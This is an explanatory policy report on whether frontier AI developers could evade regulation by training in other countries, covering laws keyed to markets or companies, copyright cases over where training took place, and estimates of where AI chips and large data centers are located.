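# The geographic concentration of computing power and the relocation of frontier AI training

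## What would it mean to move frontier AI training to another country?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies produce them through training, a computation that can occupy tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Governments therefore try to regulate developers through computing power for AI, or compute. Most of this compute is in the United States. If the rules there became strict, a developer might try to train its next model in a country with looser ones. How far it could do so depends on how laws are worded, where the chips are, who may ship them, who runs the data centers that house them, and how far apart the chips in one training run can be.

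### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers called weights set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the adjusted weights are the model, and they can be stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

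The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) separates training into two stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of knowledge and takes weeks or months on very many chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. It takes less compute and more human labor. Since early 2025, developers have drawn a growing share of their gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, and the stages can also take place in different countries because the partly trained model can be sent as a file. A law that refers to "the place of training" may therefore have to account for more than one place.

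The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that size in February 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick of capacity, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision typical of training. At 40 percent of that peak, one H100 would need roughly 8,000 years to complete 10^26 FLOP, and about 29,000 of them would need 100 days. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. By late 2025, the largest data center, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month, according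 to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

Each chip in a training run typically handles part of the model or a share of the examples, and the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights before each new step. One slow link can therefore hold up the whole cluster, a group of chips that works as a single system. Sastry and colleagues write that AI clusters usually sit in large data centers because of this communication overhead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) states that, with the technology of early 2024, training a large system required chips in one location.

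Inference is the use of a finished model to answer questions. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but there are a great many answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's available compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent, or H100e, is chip capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100). During that year, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments, and a smaller part went to final training runs. A developer that wanted to move its training abroad would therefore have to decide whether to move only the final run or also the experiments that prepare for it.

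Deployment means using a model, either inside the company or as a service that customers reach through an app or a programming interface. Release means making the model available to others, and in its most open form the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Neither has to happen where the model was trained. A company can train in one country, copy the weights to a second and serve customers in a third, and each country's laws may apply.

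### Regulation as a game between governments and companies

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a looser law without changing its substance. A company does this by changing the connecting factor, which is the fact that brings an activity under a country's law, such as where a model is trained, where it is sold or where the company has its seat. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes the process as a game in three steps.

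In the first step, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. It normally starts there because it has police, officials and information there, and because enforcing a law abroad costs more. In the second, companies comply, leave the market or evade, which here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the regulating country. In the third, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The players may go through these steps several times before the game settles into one of four outcomes: the government does not regulate at all, companies comply, some comply while others evade, or companies withdraw.

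Lancieri and colleagues use Google Books as their example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense, and then offered the service to readers in Europe as well. Because copyright law is territorial and the scanning took place outside the European Union, Google avoided liability there. Lancieri and colleagues liken the scanning to training and the display of snippets to deployment. They cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018 as an example of a government countering evasion. Congress passed it after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centers. The act requires US companies to produce data under a warrant wherever the data is stored.

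The appeal of evasion depends on what a company would have to move. The authors expect evasion to be costly, perhaps prohibitively so, for a business that relies on large, indivisible physical assets in the regulating country. They expect it to be much cheaper for digital goods, which a company can copy for almost nothing and supply over the internet. Frontier training has features of both. Its equipment fills large buildings and draws a great deal of power, but its product is a file, so a country with strict rules could lose the training and still receive the model.

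Even digital firms don't evade regulation very often, partly because they expect governments to respond by extending their rules abroad. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers foreign developers whose models affect the EU market. Lancieri and colleagues still see an incentive to train outside the EU, since its copyright law may not apply to training elsewhere. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) also argues that the Act leaves openings for regulatory arbitrage despite its broad reach.

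A country with light rules gains jobs and exports from the companies that move there, which gives it a reason to keep the rules light. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland's efforts to attract technology firms as an example. The permissive country may also be the United States itself. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they read the executive order of January 2025 that rescinded several federal AI safety measures as a possible invitation to move operations there. Chips are abundant in the United States, which would make it easier for a European developer to move there and harder for a developer already there to leave.

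### Three kinds of move

International law offers several grounds on which a state may claim authority over a data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the US government has a "jurisdictional hook" into a data center that a US company runs in another country. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) adds that the European Union can put pressure on foreign developers because they want to sell in its market. "Moving training abroad" can mean at least three different things, and each removes different means of state control.

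Larch is an invented developer with its headquarters and engineers in California. It rents chips in Texas from a US cloud company and sells mainly to American customers. Suppose the United States began requiring a license for training runs above 10^26 FLOP and Country B had no such rule.

Larch could place new chips in Country B. It or its cloud company would order perhaps 30,000 of them, find a site with enough electric power and build a data center there. The training run would then take place outside US territory. But if US law controls the export of the chips, the government can refuse permission to ship them or attach conditions. Larch and most of its customers are American, and the company that operates the site may well be too.

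Larch could instead train on chips already in Country B through remote access. Its engineers would stay in California, send code and data over a network, and receive a file of weights back. No hardware crosses a border, so Larch needs no export license for chips, although conditions from the original export may still bind the chips' owner. This is a small change for a company that already rents its hardware, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Larch would still be tied to the United States through its headquarters, staff and market, and using a US operator in Country B would add another tie.

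Larch could instead move the company by setting up a new parent abroad, transferring its intellectual property and persuading its engineers to follow. Only this option changes the company's nationality, but it doesn't by itself move any training. If Larch keeps renting computing power in Texas, its training runs still take place in the US, and the government can order its US provider to keep records. Executive Order 14110 had already called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models above the threshold.

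Which tie matters depends on how the imagined license law defines its scope. If it covers runs on US soil, Larch can avoid it with either of the first two moves. If it covers every run by a US company, wherever the chips are, Larch itself has to move abroad. If it covers every model sold in the United States, none of the three moves helps, and Larch can avoid the law only by giving up its American customers, which Lancieri and colleagues would call withdrawal rather than evasion.

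### The fear of flight and the reply to it

Concern about moving AI training abroad arose with the first plans to regulate AI through compute. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records of very large training runs, check that the runs followed the rules, and in some cases cut off developers who broke them. They warned that this could lead to regulatory flight, with developers and cloud companies relocating or moving their workloads to places with lower standards. If one country acted alone, even the United States with its large share of the cloud market, it could lose both customers and oversight. Malicious actors and high-risk projects would then end up where scrutiny was weakest. The big providers already had data centers in many countries, which customers could use remotely. Some governments might encourage such moves, much as Ireland had attracted multinationals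 with low corporate taxes.

Heim and colleagues raised this as a concern, without estimating how many companies would leave, and asked for research on how readily the markets for compute and AI would respond to regulation. Smaller countries face a similar problem that has little to do with chips. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, raises the concern that the UK's limited market could leave it open to regulatory flight, presumably because a developer loses less by leaving a small market.

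One remedy in the 2024 paper leads directly to the usual reply. The United States and its allies controlled the manufacture of advanced chips, so they could form a club and deny chips to countries that refused to adopt adequate oversight. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects. A government can count them and keep people from using them, as Sastry and colleagues stress, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Put together, these points yield an argument that developers cannot do much with the threat to train elsewhere:

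1. Most of the chips suited to frontier training are in the United States.
2. They cannot move freely. New chips can often leave for another country only with the permission of the US government.
3. Large sites abroad remain under US influence, because US companies supply, finance, operate or rent them.
4. Frontier training needs large sites. A developer cannot make do with many small ones.
5. Therefore regulatory arbitrage is possible mainly in deployment and release: developers can still choose freely where to offer their models and where to publish them, but not where to train them.

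*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes the fourth premise as an assumption that proposals to regulate compute often rely on. It adds that frontier developers prefer to concentrate their hardware in large clusters.

The first premise applies to every route Larch could take, including emigration, because a company that has moved abroad still needs somewhere to train. The second makes it hard for Larch to get new chips in Country B, and the third makes it hard to escape cleanly to chips already there. Without the fourth, Larch could try to assemble its 30,000 chips from a dozen minor sites with no US company involved.

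The conclusion requires stronger versions of these premises. The first has to be true of absolute numbers as well as shares, because a country with a small share of the world's chips could still have enough for one frontier run. The third has to mean more than a legal claim, because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, a government with jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily control it. Control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. And US influence over a site in Country B would hold Larch to the license only if Washington chose to use that influence for that purpose.

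## Which AI rules could a developer escape by training elsewhere?

The main AI laws in the European Union, China, California and New York apply to a model when it reaches customers, or to the company that made it, so a developer that moves only its training must still follow them. Moving training can help a developer avoid two other kinds of rule. Copyright law applies country by country, and an English court has already had to consider where a training run happened. Licenses, caps and pauses for training could work the same way, although nearly all of them are still proposals.

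### Laws that follow the model or the company

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The place of training is not part of the test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the Act's requirements for the largest models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. If the model is offered in Europe, the security duty applies whether the data center is in Texas or Frankfurt. A company that trained in Frankfurt but sold only in Asia would owe very little under the Act, which exempts research and development before a market launch. To escape the Act, a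 developer has to keep its model off the EU market, wherever it trains.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, have a similar structure. They apply to services that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, and they don't cover organizations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Some of the duties concern training. A provider must use data and underlying models from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Because these duties apply to anyone who offers such a service, a Chinese company that trains abroad and launches in Shanghai has the same duties as one that trains in China.

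The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definitions do not specify where the training must happen. Some duties, such as publishing a transparency report, arise when the developer deploys a model. Others do not depend on customers. A developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Handing the training to a foreign subsidiary would not bring a large company below the revenue threshold, because the law counts the revenue of companies under common control together. Dividing the work into stages would not help either, because the 10^26 total includes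 later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, in whole or in part. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that make its duties similar to those of SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Development is only one of the three grounds for coverage, so a company that trained its models in Ohio would still come under the act if it served New Yorkers.

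| Law | What brings a developer under it | Status in December 2026 | Does moving only the training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | In force | No |
| China's interim measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | In force | No |
| California's SB 53 | Having trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | In force | No |
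| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating the model in New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Only if the developer has no other link to New York |
| Larch's imagined license for runs on US soil | Training in the United States | Hypothetical | Yes |

Congress has not displaced the two state laws. The main attempts to override state AI rules over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). None is a statute. The December 2025 order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The commission's draft statement treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts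 with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

Bills in Congress differ on whether federal law should override state AI laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a House draft of June 2026 that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, also in the House, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53. In November, however, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors called for a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. The outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, takes the same approach. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release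 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling". Democrats will hold both chambers from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the change, perhaps alongside a federal standard.

### Licenses, caps and pauses

A rule about sales takes effect when a model reaches customers. That is too late if the danger comes from building the model or using it inside the company, and American plaintiffs and legislators have begun to target these earlier stages. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces a state lawsuit accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A few days earlier, advocacy groups had sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according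 to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If a court ordered a company to stop, the order would bind the company even if it used chips in another country.

The proposal closest to a direct limit on training is a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would cap the compute that goes into building more capable systems. Large frontier developers would report every month how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. After making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options, the emergency services office could set limits and delay the internal use of models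 that automate AI research. A package that lawmakers presented the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The effect of such a cap depends almost entirely on its connecting factor. If it covered only chips in California, developers with clusters in Texas or Georgia could ignore it from the start. If it covered developers as SB 53 defines them, it would formally apply to their training in any data center in the world. Evaluators would still have to check the compute reports, which would be harder in a foreign data center whose operator had no duty to let them in or hand over its records.

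*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a federal bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from the same month that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The SAFE AI Act outline includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A power to block or stop a model differs from a license to train one. If it applied only to models offered in the United States, it would cover them wherever they were trained, but a developer could still build a model abroad and use it there.

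A government might still prefer to regulate the training run itself. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate training compute before they start, and that outsiders such as chip suppliers can verify it. This is why Executive Order 14110 could require notice of planned training as well as of finished models. A sale can't trigger a rule that applies before the model exists, so the drafter has to base the rule on the location of the training, the company doing it, or a stated plan to sell the model.

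A developer could also escape a territorial rule by splitting a training run between countries. Suppose Larch needed a license for runs above 10^26 FLOP on US soil. It could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP in Country B, send the partly trained weights to Texas and use another 6 × 10^25 there. Training the model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, yet neither country would have hosted a run above the threshold. Counting all the compute that has gone into a model, as SB 53 does, closes this gap. For ordinary thresholds, Heim and Koessler instead recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent and is awkward to measure each time. That is sensible where the law applies to the developer wherever it trains, but under a territorial license Larch could do the pre-training abroad and all later work at home without a license. This loophole has grown as post-training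 has become more important.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright is the only field where the location of training has already decided part of a major AI case. Stability AI, a London company, developed Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the company in the English High Court for training the model on Getty's pictures without permission.

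Getty first claimed that Stability had directly infringed its copyright by copying its photographs for training, which only the rights holder may do. UK copyright covers copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that the training happened there. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* reports that Getty dropped this claim at the close of the trial for lack of evidence, along with a related claim about its database rights. The court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs would have been lawful in London. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later recorded this in her order, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

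With its remaining copyright claim, Getty tried to make the place of training irrelevant. A person can be liable under UK law for importing or dealing in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can count if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability would have infringed copyright if it had produced the model weights in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On this theory, anyone who brought the weights into the country could be liable even though the training took place abroad.

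The court accepted half of the argument in its judgment of November 4, 2025. As Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights can in principle qualify. But the judge held that the weights of Stable Diffusion are not an infringing copy because they do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty argues, according to Tobitt (2025), that an article can be an infringing copy even if nobody has made an actual copy. The judge thought the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. The entry for *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* in the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists the appeal as pending.

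If the judgment stands, a developer in London can train abroad, bring the weights home and face no British copyright claim over the training. If Getty wins, importing the weights makes British copyright law apply, and training abroad loses most of its advantage. Even then, a developer could presumably keep the weights on a foreign server and let British customers use them over a network, since nobody would have imported an article. A Munich court took a different view of what weights contain in November 2025, when it held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. On that reasoning, a developer that brings such weights into a country also brings in infringing copies.

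The case doesn't show that Stability trained abroad to avoid British law, and its motive played no part in the outcome. Nor did Stability escape copyright law altogether, since Getty has brought a parallel case in a federal court in California. Training abroad replaces one country's copyright law with another's, which helps the developer only if the second is more permissive. In the United States, that depends largely on whether the courts accept training as fair use.

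The EU has tried to stop developers from avoiding its copyright rules by training elsewhere. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, adds that this should hold wherever the copying for training takes place, so that nobody gains a competitive advantage from lower standards abroad. As in Getty's theory, the arrival of the model triggers the duty. But the Act makes respect for EU rules a condition of selling in the EU, and doesn't turn copying in Virginia into an infringement of, say, French copyright.

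A photographer cannot collect damages under Article 53, but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The article requires providers to have and follow a copyright policy. The sentence about training abroad is in a recital, which guides how the law is read but is not binding by itself. The incentive that Lancieri and colleagues saw to train outside the EU therefore partly remains, because doing so can spare a developer infringement claims, though not the Commission's supervision.

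### The United States as the looser jurisdiction

A developer looking for light rules on training currently has more reason to move to the United States than to leave it, though most discussion of regulatory flight imagines developers leaving. Since Executive Order 14110 was revoked, no federal rule requires developers to get a license for a training run or even to report one. The United States also has 54 percent of the world's compute capacity, according to an estimate cited by Richardson and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already train there, so they would not need to move to find light rules and plenty of chips.

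The state laws change this very little. In its legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls SB 53, which Anthropic supported, "a very light-touch approach". The committee reports that lawmakers met objections by removing independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour. Nobody would build a data center abroad to avoid a $1 million fine, even if moving the training did avoid it.

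AI rules have given developers little reason to leave the United States, so the fact that they have stayed is poor evidence for or against the claim that the chips keep them there. That claim is the usual reply to the fear that regulation will drive developers away. Testing it would require a rule that is burdensome and that applies based on where a model is trained. California's proposed cap might be burdensome enough, but whether it depended on the place of training would be determined by its final wording.

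Developers outside the United States already have a reason to train there. A European company worried about copyright claims at home can train in Virginia by remote access, though it would still have to comply with the AI Act if it sold in Europe.

### Moves between US states

US export rules don't limit where in the country a company can use chips, so it can truck them from California to Nevada, or rent them in Georgia, without asking for permission. If a state law applied only to models trained in that state, developers could avoid it far more easily than a federal law.

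Developers would currently gain nothing by training elsewhere. Larch already trains in Texas, but it is still a frontier developer under California's SB 53 if its models are large enough. Moving within California would not help either, because the act bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Moving a training run out of New York would remove one basis for applying that state's act to Larch, but the act would still apply because Larch has customers there.

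Moving the company is a more serious option. SB 53's wording would still cover a developer that left California, but the state's courts would need some other connection to the developer to enforce the law. Sales to Californians would normally provide one. The Constitution also limits how far one state may govern conduct in another, although it leaves a good deal of room. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs that farmers in other states had raised in cramped pens. That law governed sales within California. A state cap on a company's training compute that applied wherever the chips were, and whether or not the company sold the model in the state, would go further and be easier to challenge in court.

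Developers can also fight a law, which costs less than moving. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and the state rewrote the act before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complains that it drops many of the safety and testing requirements.

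## Where are the chips, and who controls them?

About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and five American companies own a similar share of the world total. The first premise of the argument against flight is therefore correct about shares of compute. It is less secure for a single training run, because the quarter outside the United States amounts to millions of H100-equivalents. Whether a developer could train a frontier model on those chips depends on how many of them are in one place and on who owns and rents them.

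### National shares of compute

There is no official count of AI chips by country, so researchers infer one from trade records, company statements and satellite images. The newest estimate uses trade records and comes from an explorer that the research group Epoch AI launched on October 27, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent in China.

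The method relies on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a finished chip to its memory and connections, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Most of the world's supply therefore appears in customs records when it is shipped from Taiwan to its users. Chips that China makes for itself may never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds them from production data.

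Customs records describe goods, so researchers have to work out how much computing capacity a shipment contained. The records can also place chips in the wrong country if a buyer re-exports them without declaring it. This could matter for China, where smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

China's share of the world's AI hardware depends heavily on whether it is measured in chips or computing capacity. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing capacity, so the average chip in China is a little over half as powerful as the world average. 何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls.

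National shares of AI computing capacity measured "since 2022" mostly reflect recent deliveries. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70 percent of the capacity in use at any moment is less than a year old, and over 90 percent is less than two years old. National shares can therefore change quickly. The United States increased its share in the first half of 2026, when it took 78 percent of new compute.

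An older estimate from Epoch AI is based on known clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). According to this estimate, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind these data, adds that Britain, Germany and Japan, traditional supercomputing powers, now play only a marginal part.

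The cluster database can include only what somebody has announced, reported or leaked. Its entries cite press releases and news stories, and they range from working systems to a rumored $200 billion Meta campus marked "unlikely". A company that keeps quiet about its chips is missing. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who drew charts from Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. But the database also misses clusters in other countries, so China's actual share could be below 15 percent.

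The two methods miss different things, so their agreement on the United States is fairly good evidence. Their estimates for China differ more. Part of that gap may reflect a real change, because the world's stock of chips more than tripled between the two estimates and official Nvidia exports to China paused for part of that time. Richardson and colleagues cite a much lower estimate for the United States, 54 percent, perhaps because it covers data centers in general and not only AI chips.

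Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Applying the customs shares to that total gives about 14 million for the United States, 2 million for China and 3.6 million for all other countries together. These figures have probably doubled since. Liang (2026), in the trade paper Digitimes, reports that the 60-odd large sites Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026 had a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide. This would put the world total at about 44 million.

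### The largest data centers

A country's total computing power doesn't show whether its chips are concentrated on one campus or spread over many buildings, so Epoch AI also keeps a list of individual sites, which had grown to 99 by late November 2026. It counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and have the same chip owner or operator. The five sites with the most computing power are all in the United States. The table lists these five, followed by two Chinese sites for comparison. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

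| Site | Location | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Bayin Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 221 | 123,000 |
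| Horinger | Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

The five American sites together have about 4.9 million H100e, more than twice the estimate for all of China at the end of 2025. Such figures go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to New Carlisle, but the table uses Epoch AI's newer figures.

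Outsiders can estimate numbers like these from satellite images, as they have for Huawei's Horinger campus. Huawei cleared the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page uses images up to August 2026 and counts a building as operational when its structure is complete and its cooling fans are turning, which leaves colored traces in the images. Cars parked in front of one building were a further clue. The page estimates how much power the computers can draw from the amount of cooling equipment, then uses that and the likely chip type to estimate capacity. By these estimates, the campus had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and another building should raise the total to about 104,000 in late December.

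Epoch AI reports that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Horinger's estimated 170 megawatts, that means a range of about 120 to 240. The list is also incomplete, because Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that will eventually reach about 100 megawatts, although it uses a lower cutoff outside the United States to keep the coverage balanced. Smaller sites are harder to find, and together they account for a significant amount of power.

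Horinger and Colossus 2 can still be usefully compared, because the gap between them is far larger than the error. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and on the newer figures it is about 5.5 percent. Colossus 2 has seven times as much power as Horinger but eighteen times as much compute. Huawei fills the Horinger campus with its own Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which deliver much less computation per watt than the newest American chips, so the chips limit Horinger's capacity more than the electricity does.

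Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page describes a campus 50% larger than Horinger. Like Horinger, it is in Inner Mongolia and uses Ascend 910C chips. VNET, the operator, has said that the campus is meant for large language models and handles training requests. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, about half the current size of Fairwater Atlanta.

### How long would a training run take?

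A simple formula turns these capacities into training times:

time = run size ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. The chips lose the rest while waiting for data or for one another.

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 29 days on one million H100e, which is about the size of Stargate Abilene. Each H100e performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 percent utilization one million of them would perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second and finish the run in 2.5 million seconds. Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, would need 357 days at the same utilization.

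| Run size (FLOP) | H100e needed to finish in 100 days | Time at Horinger | Time at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 36 days | 2 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 6 months | 10 days |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 1 year | 20 days |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 720,000 | 2.4 years | 7 weeks |

These times assume that the developer has the whole site to itself, that fast links connect its buildings and that nothing breaks down. Site owners often divide their capacity among several users and jobs, so a real run would usually take longer. The 40 percent may also be too high for Horinger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their performance in real use.

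A developer that could do the entire run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, however, would halve all the times in the table, and Horinger would need six months for 10^27 FLOP. This arithmetic uses short, imprecise numbers, and an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second, twice the figure in the formula. Epoch AI uses chips' top 8-bit speed to convert them into H100e, but the formula uses the lower 16-bit speed because developers have more commonly trained with 16-bit numbers.

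A year-long training run at Horinger would take more than three times as long as GPT-4's did. If the largest runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, a developer that starts a frontier-sized run there will finish it when the largest runs are four or five times bigger. The developer would also have no chips left at the site for experiments or for serving customers.

### How many countries could host a frontier run?

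Nobody outside the companies knows how large the biggest training runs of 2026 were. Epoch AI noted in May that it had limited data on closed models from after early 2025. Among the largest runs with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. It probably took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Until then, the compute used in frontier runs had grown four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 took between 2 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

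The available hardware could have supplied nearly that much compute. In late February 2026 the largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had about 490,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, enough for 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. So 10^27 FLOP is a cautious estimate for a frontier run in late 2026, and the true figure may be two or three times higher.

Public data clearly show only one country, the United States, with sites that could each finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 100 days. It has at least five. Neither of the two Inner Mongolian campuses could do it, since even the larger, Bayin Ulanqab, would need almost eight months. Epoch AI names two sites in the Malaysian state of Johor as examples of large facilities outside the United States, but no foreign site comes near the top five American ones. Many of the other very large foreign sites in the cluster database, such as Stargate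 UAE in Abu Dhabi, were still only planned when Epoch AI listed them.

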